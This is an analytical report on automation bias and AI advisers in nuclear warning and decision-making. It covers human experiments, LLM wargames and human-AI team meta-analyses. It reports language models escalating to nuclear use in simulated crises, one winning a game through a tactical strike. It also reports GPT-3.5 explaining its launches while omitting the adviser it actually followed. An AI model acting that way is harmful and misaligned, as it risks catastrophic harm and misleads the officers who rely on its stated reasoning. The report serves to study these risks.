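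The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5%) as when it had not (4.6%), whereas the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The habit is sensible, but it could not have made the cadets more accurate here, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so a "tested" adviser was wrong as often as an untested one.

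The comparison also cannot establish that West Point's training made the difference. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6% completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who volunteered may have been more careful or more interested in AI. The cadets had won places at a selective academy, and 72% of them were men, against 43% of the public sample. They were American students tested in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and was tested in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI's mistakes familiar to millions of people. The cadets were also much better at the task, so they had better reason to keep their first answer. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences but not all of them. Kahn and colleagues accept that they have not proved that training was the cause. Randomly choosing which cadets receive the training, and testing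 everyone afterwards, would be a much stronger design.

The time limits of ten and seven seconds put the cadets under some pressure, but little else resembled a military crisis. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The design also could not test omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest repeating it with non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid-career and late-career officers. The last group is more like the people who would assess a nuclear warning. Older officers have more experience of false alarms and equipment faults than a 22-year-old cadet, but they may also have spent years with systems that nearly always worked.

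### When less bias means more errors

Kahn and colleagues counted every switch to wrong AI advice as automation bias. But someone with a very good adviser will sometimes accept wrong advice without relying on the adviser too much.

Suppose that an officer working alone identifies 77 aircraft in 100 correctly, as the cadets did in practice, that an AI adviser identifies 95 correctly, and that their errors are independent. An officer who always follows the adviser makes five errors instead of 23, but about four of those five are on aircraft that the officer would have identified correctly alone. An experiment that measured only responses to wrong advice would show this officer following it every time, and would show no bias in an officer who ignored the adviser and made 23 errors.

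If the adviser is right only half the time, as in the aircraft experiments, always following it would produce 50 errors in 100 cases, so the officer who ignores it does much better. The cadets' reluctance to switch was therefore a good policy in this test, but with a more accurate adviser they might have missed many correct answers. The published results do not give the two groups' final accuracy after advice, so we cannot tell which group made fewer mistakes.

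For ordinary military tasks, an armed force can measure how often its people and its software are right, and train its people to rely on the software accordingly. For aircraft identification, for example, exercises supply plenty of aircraft whose identity the examiners know. A nuclear warning crew can measure false alarms in the same way, but it can estimate how reliably its software would detect a real mass attack only from simulations and missile tests. So nobody can say with confidence how much trust in the software would be too much.

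## Simulated nuclear crises with AI advisers and AI decision-makers

In a simulated crisis, researchers control both the evidence and the advice, so they can see how people respond when a machine warns of a nuclear attack without good grounds. Few studies test people this way. Most put language models in the leader's place instead, which reveals a lot about the models' choices but little about how a person would use their advice.

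### An adviser that had never been wrong

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's Effective Altruism Forum summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in roughly Petrov's position. Each participant faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they received 25 warning indicators of varying seriousness and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and to decide whether to strike first.

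Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that Tao had manipulated, but which they believed came from an AI model trained on military data. The assessment supposedly drew on the same 25 indicators, so it offered only a second reading of evidence that the participants already had. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. One group's adviser was reliable in all four, while the other group's adviser failed once by giving an absurdly high figure for a low-risk crisis.

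In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the adviser put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Adviser's record in the first four crises | Participants who launched in the fifth |
|---|---|
| No adviser | 8.8% |
| Reliable every time | 31.4% |
| Failed once | 9.1% |

If the percentages include all 113 people, the only group sizes and launch counts that fit them are 3 launches among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44. With so few launches, the size of the effect is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the increase in the launch rate runs from 1.1 times (almost no increase) to 12 times.

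Across the five crises, people tended to launch once they thought the chance of an attack was above about 61%, so the adviser's estimate of 67% was just high enough to affect the decision to launch. Even if that estimate had been right, about one in three such strikes would have started a nuclear war with a country that was not about to attack.

Tao acknowledges the study's limits. About 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and the main result depends on a single test crisis. The thesis had not been peer-reviewed when Tao posted the summary. The study also had no group with a human adviser, so participants might have followed a trusted analyst just as readily. This is plausible because Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched more often for a well-tested human analyst than for a well-tested AI.

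The bias could be smaller or larger in a real crisis. Leaders would presumably take more care than people filling in a survey, and they may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under far more stress, and a real system might analyse thousands of indicators that nobody could check in time. Its operators might have trusted it for years, whereas the participants had seen the simulated system work four times.

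### Training with an adviser that fails

One earlier failure seemed to remove the bias, which is the most useful result for armed forces. People who had seen the adviser fail launched about as often as people with no adviser, and its assessment did not significantly change their own estimates of the risk. Tao therefore recommends exercises in which the software sometimes goes badly wrong. Such exercises would be cheap and would give crews experience of failures that they would not get from a reliable system.

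The evidence for this remedy is thin. The groups were so small that the true launch rates could differ by more than ten percentage points in either direction, even though the observed rates were similar. The training and the test also used the same kind of failure, an alarming assessment of unalarming data, and were only minutes apart. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the lesson would last through months of uneventful watch duty or apply to other faults.

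The experiment also cannot show whether the training improved people's judgement or just made them distrust the adviser, because the fifth crisis tested only a bad warning. People who had watched the adviser fail might also have ignored a correct warning of an attack that the indicators made hard to see. A better design would give some participants a bad warning and others a good one, and check whether the training helped people to tell them apart.

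Tao gave the same survey to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each condition. Without an adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the adviser that had always been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation left out the adviser and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. An officer who read that explanation would think a second system had independently confirmed the threat, when it had only repeated the first system's mistake.

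For that reason, Tao advises armed forces that use several AI systems to keep each system from seeing the others' conclusions. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the advice follows the same logic as requiring two independent sensors.

### Language models in the leader's place

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented countries with language models making the decisions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) lists Meta's Llama-2 Chat and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude among the models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that a few games ended in nuclear use.

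The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues put national security experts and language models through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models tended to be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. They also failed to respond sensibly to differences between opponents. But players had no nuclear options, so the study is not evidence that models are more willing than experts to use nuclear weapons. Tao's experiment compared the nuclear choices of models and people directly, though most of the people were not experts. Across all five crises, GPT-3.5 launched significantly more often than people did, while the difference for GPT-4 fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

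*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study from February 2026, attracted the most attention. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

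In every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only a description of each option, not the score Payne had given it for how escalatory it was.

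The rules rewarded escalation, because the side with the higher-scoring action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a lead of five points won the game. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Only the player who suffered the accident knew it was accidental.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study on both points. The criticism is fair, and it may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options for conceding, since giving ground brought a player closer to losing. But the rules cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with and without a deadline under the same scoring system. In games without a deadline, it rarely went beyond nuclear threats and lost all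 four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use every time and won six of eight.

That change may be partly due to the briefings, which were more frightening in the scenarios with deadlines. One warned that failure to act preemptively "means certain destruction". Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the time limit from the rest of the scenario.

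### What the reported 95% counts

Many news reports said the study found that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling, which includes alerts and threats, but further down the page Payne says that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use". The paper gives the 95% figure for both signalling and tactical use, probably meaning 20 of the 21 games in each case.

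The figure for tactical use includes every action scored 450 or more, two of which are threats.

| Score | Option | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | A tactical strike on a military target |
| 575 | Escalatory Nuclear Action | A strike on a military base in the enemy's homeland |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of strategic ones |
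| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | A threat to major cities with a demand for surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Preparation of a strategic strike, with a last chance to yield |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | An attack on the capital and population centres |

A game in which one side threatened cities but nobody fired would therefore count as tactical use. Payne seems to have found only three such threats before any nuclear strike, so most of the 20 games probably included a strike, but the exact number is unclear.

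The counts also include accidents. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and an expanded campaign, respectively, but accidents turned these into all-out war.

Axios reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including announcements. For actions scoring 450 or more, the paper gives the rate as 18% in one passage and 14% in another. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported tactical nuclear use in about 75% of games, which may be an average of the three models' rates (86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2). It also noted that the study had not been peer reviewed.

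The percentage of games also differs greatly from the percentage of choices. The 21 games lasted 329 turns, so the players made about 650 choices. Payne counts 28 choices of 450 or more that had a following turn in which to observe the response. Even if both players had also chosen 450 or more on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of choices. The figure per game matters more for a model left in charge of a country, since a single nuclear strike would be catastrophic, while the figure per choice is closer to what an officer would see from a model that drafts a single recommendation.

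### Other tests and newer models

The largest later test used single questions instead of games. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Washington think tank where Jensen and Reynolds work, ran it with the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models each answered every version of every scenario five times. The models included GPT-5.2, newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used, and several Chinese models. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

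The eight models rarely chose nuclear use, with rates ranging from 0% of answers for Claude to 1.9% for Gemini. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

This seems to contradict Payne's result, but much of the gap could come from the length of his games. Suppose that two players each use a nuclear weapon on a random 2% of their turns. Over a 16-turn game, about the average length in Payne's study, they make 32 choices, and the chance of at least one nuclear strike is:

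1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48, or 48%

Differences in design probably explain the rest of the gap. The models in the later test had no opponent who might escalate, no territory to lose and no deadline. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic strike as an option, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or use 4.2 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek did so 8.3 points more often. Five models showed no significant change.

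An exercise closer to a replication of the wargames produced less escalation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The organisers expected escalation because of Rivera's and Payne's findings. In the first run, the states held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The organisers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players set their own agendas in both runs, whereas Payne's briefings stressed what a player would lose by backing down. Two runs are limited evidence, but they suggest that nuclear escalation in these games depends heavily on the goals the designer gives the players.

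All these results apply only to the model versions tested. They do not reliably predict what the newest systems of late 2026 would choose, or what any model would choose inside a military system with its own instructions and data.

### When a launch in a game counts as an error

The launches in Tao's experiment can reasonably be called errors, because the adviser's warning did not match the indicators and participants could see both. But in Payne's games, a nuclear strike could be a good move. In one contest for mineral deposits, the winner was whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind before the last turn, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Judged by the rules of the game, its earlier restraint in other games was a mistake.

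Most people would still call that strike a catastrophe, but that is a value judgement the game cannot score. Jensen and colleagues decided not to mark any answer as correct, partly because experts disagree sharply about such cases. They also had no human answers for comparison, and even if they had, a departure from expert opinion would not always be a mistake.

Some errors, most clearly errors of prediction, can still be measured without agreement on when to use nuclear weapons. Payne asked each model to forecast its opponent's next action and compared the forecast with what happened. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the hidden scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponent by 200 points or more in 11% of its forecasts. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign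 of weakening resolve. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and won; in a real crisis, Claude's mistake would be the same kind of failure as missing an attack.

Inconsistency is another sign of error. If a model answers the same question five times and recommends a nuclear option twice, at least two of the answers are wrong, assuming one kind of answer is right. The models in Jensen and colleagues' test mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24% of escalation prompts, and gave five identical answers on only 43%. DeepSeek mixed them on 42% of prompts and Gemini on 13%. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency.

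Consistency does not prove good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often. The models ran with a setting that allowed some random variation, and a stricter setting would make their answers more repeatable but not better.

Whether a difference is an error may also depend on the country. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This could be a bias learned in training, or it could reflect real differences in strategy. Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The researchers acknowledge that they lack the neutral standard needed to call the difference a bias.

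In the Payne scenario that comes closest to a false alarm, the briefing claimed that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike. Both sides apparently received this briefing, though neither had chosen to prepare a strike when the game began. In one game, Claude wrote that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. In another, Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4, although by then GPT-5.2 had issued several final warnings. A version in which one side received a false warning and the other did nothing threatening would be a much better test of errors caused by false alarms.

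### Singer's objection

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Peter W. Singer (2026) argues that researchers are spending too much effort on a situation that will not arise. He says that no government will let AI decide on nuclear use, and that leaders will not "blindly follow its advice contrary to their own judgment". In his view, elected politicians are too sure of themselves to let a machine choose even a Supreme Court nominee, and authoritarian leaders are still less willing to share power. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

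Singer is probably right that governments gave up little by promising not to delegate nuclear decisions to AI, because they had no wish to delegate them. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021, before those promises, that the United States should pledge not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department staff called the idea "weird" and asked why anyone would do that.

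However, he says that a New York Post headline about Payne's study was accurate when it described AI models as more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The study had no human players, so it cannot support that comparison.

The weak point in Singer's argument is the phrase "contrary to their own judgment", because advice can change the judgement itself. In Tao's experiment, people with the reliable adviser launched more often and also raised their own estimates of the risk. They still made the decision themselves, and many may have felt that they were acting on their own reading of the evidence. A confident president could be just as susceptible to this influence, because he would defend the conclusion as his own.

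A president may also receive advice from AI without knowing it. McGuire supports keeping the launch decision with the president, but he says that AI "has to be throughout" the command and warning system and expects it to improve detection. A general could then give the president an assessment that an officer got from software, and a president too proud to defer to a machine might still defer to the general.

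Language models could also affect which options reach a leader. Singer himself warns that leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas raised. If staff used a model to draft those ideas, its tendency to suggest nuclear threats could matter even though it almost never recommends nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues' test may exaggerate that tendency, because it forced a choice from five options. They reran a small sample of prompts, not all of them about escalation, and let all eight models propose alternatives. The new proposals tended to combine existing options or attach conditions to them, and only one of 40 had a nuclear element.

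No experiment has tested this with real leaders or with the officers who brief them. Singer's description of leaders also implies a risk he does not discuss. If the software correctly reported that an alarm was false while the president was convinced that an attack had begun, the same refusal to defer could lead him to order a launch.

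## What experiments show about people and AI judging together

The simulated crises showed that a machine's advice can change a person's judgement, but not whether people with a good adviser make fewer mistakes overall. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments on more ordinary tasks, such as reading medical images. In these experiments, a human-machine team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than either the person or the machine alone.

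Suppose an officer classifies 80 of 100 radar tracks correctly, the software classifies 90 correctly, and the officer using the software classifies 86 correctly. This is augmentation without synergy, because the software has helped the officer but would have got four more right alone. Governments that promise to keep a human in the loop have ruled out using the software alone, so augmentation measures what they gain by adding it. When there is no synergy, the gap between the software's score and the team's shows how much accuracy they may lose by keeping the promise.

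### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task.

The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how much scores vary from one participant to another), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team was about 2.3 points less accurate than whatever it was compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

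| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when deciding among options or giving a number | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when choosing between two options | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| The same, when creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
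| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the teams did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Teams did better at creating content than at making decisions, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, too few to establish that teams outperform both people and AI alone at those tasks. Judging whether an attack is under way is a decision. In its simplest form it is a choice between two options, and in such choices the teams' average shortfall was fairly large. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases as decisions in which teams often did worse than AI alone.

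The most important factor was whether the person or the AI was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When there are two options and the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, so overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the times he does so. In the earlier example, the officer identifies 77 aircraft in 100 correctly and the AI adviser identifies 95. They would disagree on about 26 aircraft, and the officer would be right on only about four of those. He would improve on the AI only if he overrode it mostly on those four. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

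These averages don't predict how a particular team will do. In 140 of the 315 results that measured accuracy in decisions (44%), the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. Statistical tests suggest that nearly all the variation came from real differences between the experiments, not chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence made no significant difference on average.

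The figure for augmentation may also be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for synergy. The test for synergy is slightly too strict when the person and the AI are about equally good, because it compares the team with whichever had the higher measured average, and that average may be partly due to luck.

Like the totals from the flight simulator, most of these scores count every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth including a person who lowers average accuracy if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. This is probably the best argument for keeping an officer in the loop even if the software is more accurate. Supporting it requires evidence that the officer catches those errors, which an average over all errors cannot provide.

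### One experiment, three tasks

An experiment from the meta-analysis shows that the same kind of AI can help a team in one task but fail to produce synergy in another. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) describes how 225 people recruited online each labelled 30 items. Some decided whether hotel reviews were fake, others classified satellite images, and others identified birds. In each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw warnings about the kinds of items on which the AI did badly.

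The "AI" was a set of prepared answers. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate, but had it answer only 22 of the 30 items correctly, or 73%. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only three of ten items of two difficult types. The third group of participants saw a warning with each of those ten items, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate for this type of item.

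| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the satellite task, people were already about 90% accurate alone, and the AI made no significant difference to their overall score.

The bird task included two kinds of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, because they accepted the wrong answers. People who also saw the warnings avoided this drop in accuracy, because they could tell the woodpeckers apart and only needed to know when to rely on their own judgment.

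In the review task, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they applied to. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the AI was probably wrong but could not tell whether to override it. Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so participants could have reversed the AI's answer whenever they saw a warning. That would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%, better than either the people or the AI did alone.

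Warnings like these could help a nuclear warning crew with faults that engineers already know about. After 1983, Soviet officers could have received a warning about sunlight on high clouds, but Petrov could not, because the designers learned of the problem from his false alarm.

### Feedback and newer AI systems

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants made about 30 judgements in a single session, without practice, and were never told which of their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

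Teams did somewhat better with feedback (estimated g for synergy +0.12) than without it (−0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Teams with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than their better member (−0.31), while the estimate for teams with both was +0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48). This makes sense, because a wrong explanation can still sound convincing, and feedback lets people find out which explanations to believe.

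The evidence is tentative. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn little from feedback that is late or unreliable, or when nothing in the task helps them predict the right answer. All the results came from laboratory or online studies in which participants had only one task at a time. The research on divided attention suggests that a crew that also has to answer telephones and follow a crisis may do worse.

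The original meta-analysis covered mostly older systems. In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published a new one in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI, which produces text or images. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the teams scored 0.35 lower (0.18 to 0.52) than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Removing unusual experiments reduced the difference to 0.20.

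Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task tended to do better by both standards. The researchers consider this a tentative finding to test in future experiments, because they tested many such factors separately and those teams may have differed in other ways.

AI agents did nearly all the work on the new meta-analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues also had a model from a different company recheck samples of the work. It agreed with 90% of the initial decisions about which papers to consider and 83% of the later decisions about which to include, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. But they warn that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement between them does not prove accuracy.

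We can still learn little from the new results about the strongest models of late 2026, because the researchers included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish. Even with an older model, though, a team can fall far short of the AI alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a medical trial in which physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If AI systems improve faster than the people who use them, shortfalls like this could become more common.

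### Judging before seeing the machine's advice

One possible remedy is for people to make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiments worked this way, and about 31% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from experiments that did the same. In most of the rest, people saw the AI's answer while they were deciding. A judgement made first cannot be copied from the machine's, and anyone reviewing the decision later can see whether the person changed that judgement after seeing the advice.

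Having people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's may not make the final decision more accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see a diagnosis from a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. When the physicians went first, the AI then summarised where the two diagnoses agreed and disagreed.

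Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI's answer first. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that mattered most for treatment, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in one place and 87% in another, both higher than either group's score.

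Because those physicians judged first, their answers can be compared before and after they saw the AI's. They scored 75% beforehand. After seeing the AI's answer, they improved their answers on diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, since the study had no group that revised its answers without advice.

The order also affected the AI. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis anyway. A physician who saw the AI agree might have mistaken this for an independent second opinion. Everett and colleagues noticed the problem only during the study, so their trial did not fully separate the two judgements. Withholding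 the physician's answer until the model had finished would have been safer than relying on the instruction.

For nuclear warning, this suggests that the officer and the software should each record a judgement without access to the other's, and that both judgements should go up the chain of command. Commanders could then see any disagreement, but the process might take longer. Among physicians who followed the instructions, those who judged first took an average of 92 seconds longer per case. A warning crew with only a few minutes might not have that extra time.

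### How two judges' errors combine

A simple model shows how much protection a second judge adds. Suppose a warning goes forward only if both the software and an officer report an attack. When there is no attack, the software falsely reports one with probability p₁ and the officer does so with probability p₂. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm with probability p₁p₂.

If their errors are correlated, the chance is higher. Give each judge a score of 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the chance that both are 1 minus p₁p₂. The correlation r is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √[p₁(1−p₁)] and √[p₂(1−p₂)]. Rearranging gives:

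P(both raise a false alarm) = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

Suppose that the software's false-alarm rate is 1% and the officer's is 5%. If their errors are independent, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. If r is 0.3, it is:

0.0005 + 0.3 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0070, or 0.70%

That is fourteen times higher, because at a correlation of 0.3 the officer confirms about 70% of the software's false alarms instead of 5%. With these error rates, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.44, at which point the officer confirms every false alarm and adds no protection.

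Requiring both judges to agree makes missed attacks more likely, as it does with two sensors. Suppose that the software misses 2% of real attacks and the officer misses 10%. If these errors are independent, both will recognise 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%, of attacks, and the team will miss the other 11.8%. Letting either judge send the warning forward has the opposite effect, with fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. The table gives the results for both rules, using the same invented rates.

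| Who must say "attack" | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, r = 0.3 | Missed attacks, independent errors | Missed attacks, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Officer alone | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 0.70% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Either | 5.95% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Each rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Requiring both judges to agree makes false alarms rarer than with the software alone, but it makes missed attacks about six times as common, even when the judges' errors are independent. Letting either judge raise the alarm makes missed attacks rarer but false alarms more common. When the two judges' errors are correlated, the main benefit of each rule is smaller, though its harm is slightly smaller too.

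The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Shared data and automation bias could raise r, while separate data and separate first judgements should lower it.

Hospitals have tried a rule that lets either a person or an AI flag a case for further review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high enough AI risk score went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had not flagged them. The three readers together did better than conventional reading. Doctors at the meeting could reject the extra false alarms before recalling anyone.

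A warning centre could similarly let either the officer or the software call a first conference, but require stronger evidence for a serious warning. That would work only if the first conference did not automatically trigger other precautions. The threat assessment conference of 3 June 1980 did trigger them automatically.

### Dividing the work in breast cancer screening

In most experiments, the person and the AI get the same question, and the person gives the final answer. Researchers can instead decide in advance which parts of the work each should do, but the 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments of this kind. In one, an AI assigned each image to itself or a person, depending on which was more likely to classify it correctly. Together they classified 84% correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features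 that an AI used to assess patients. This raised accuracy to 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and these were slightly worse than summaries people wrote alone. Dividing the work evidently helps only if the person and the AI each get a part they do well.

The largest test of a divided system is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, which could direct the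 radiologists' attention, but it did not decide who had cancer.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These cancers are the closest equivalent to missed attacks, although some may have grown after the screening.

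| Measure | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers and the other group 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that test. With AI support, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

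In this trial, a team with AI detected more cancers without raising more false alarms. The two rules in the table could not produce that kind of improvement by themselves. The AI added information about where to look, as well as another vote. But the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows an improvement over people alone and cannot show synergy.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from detecting more cancers at screening, and a smaller part came from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have harmed the women, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

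Sorting by risk also depends on the AI putting dangerous cases in the right group. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in separate data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45% of interval cancers. Women whose cancers scored lower would have had one reader instead of two. If warning software sorted tracks in the same way, the crew might give the least attention to an unfamiliar form of attack.

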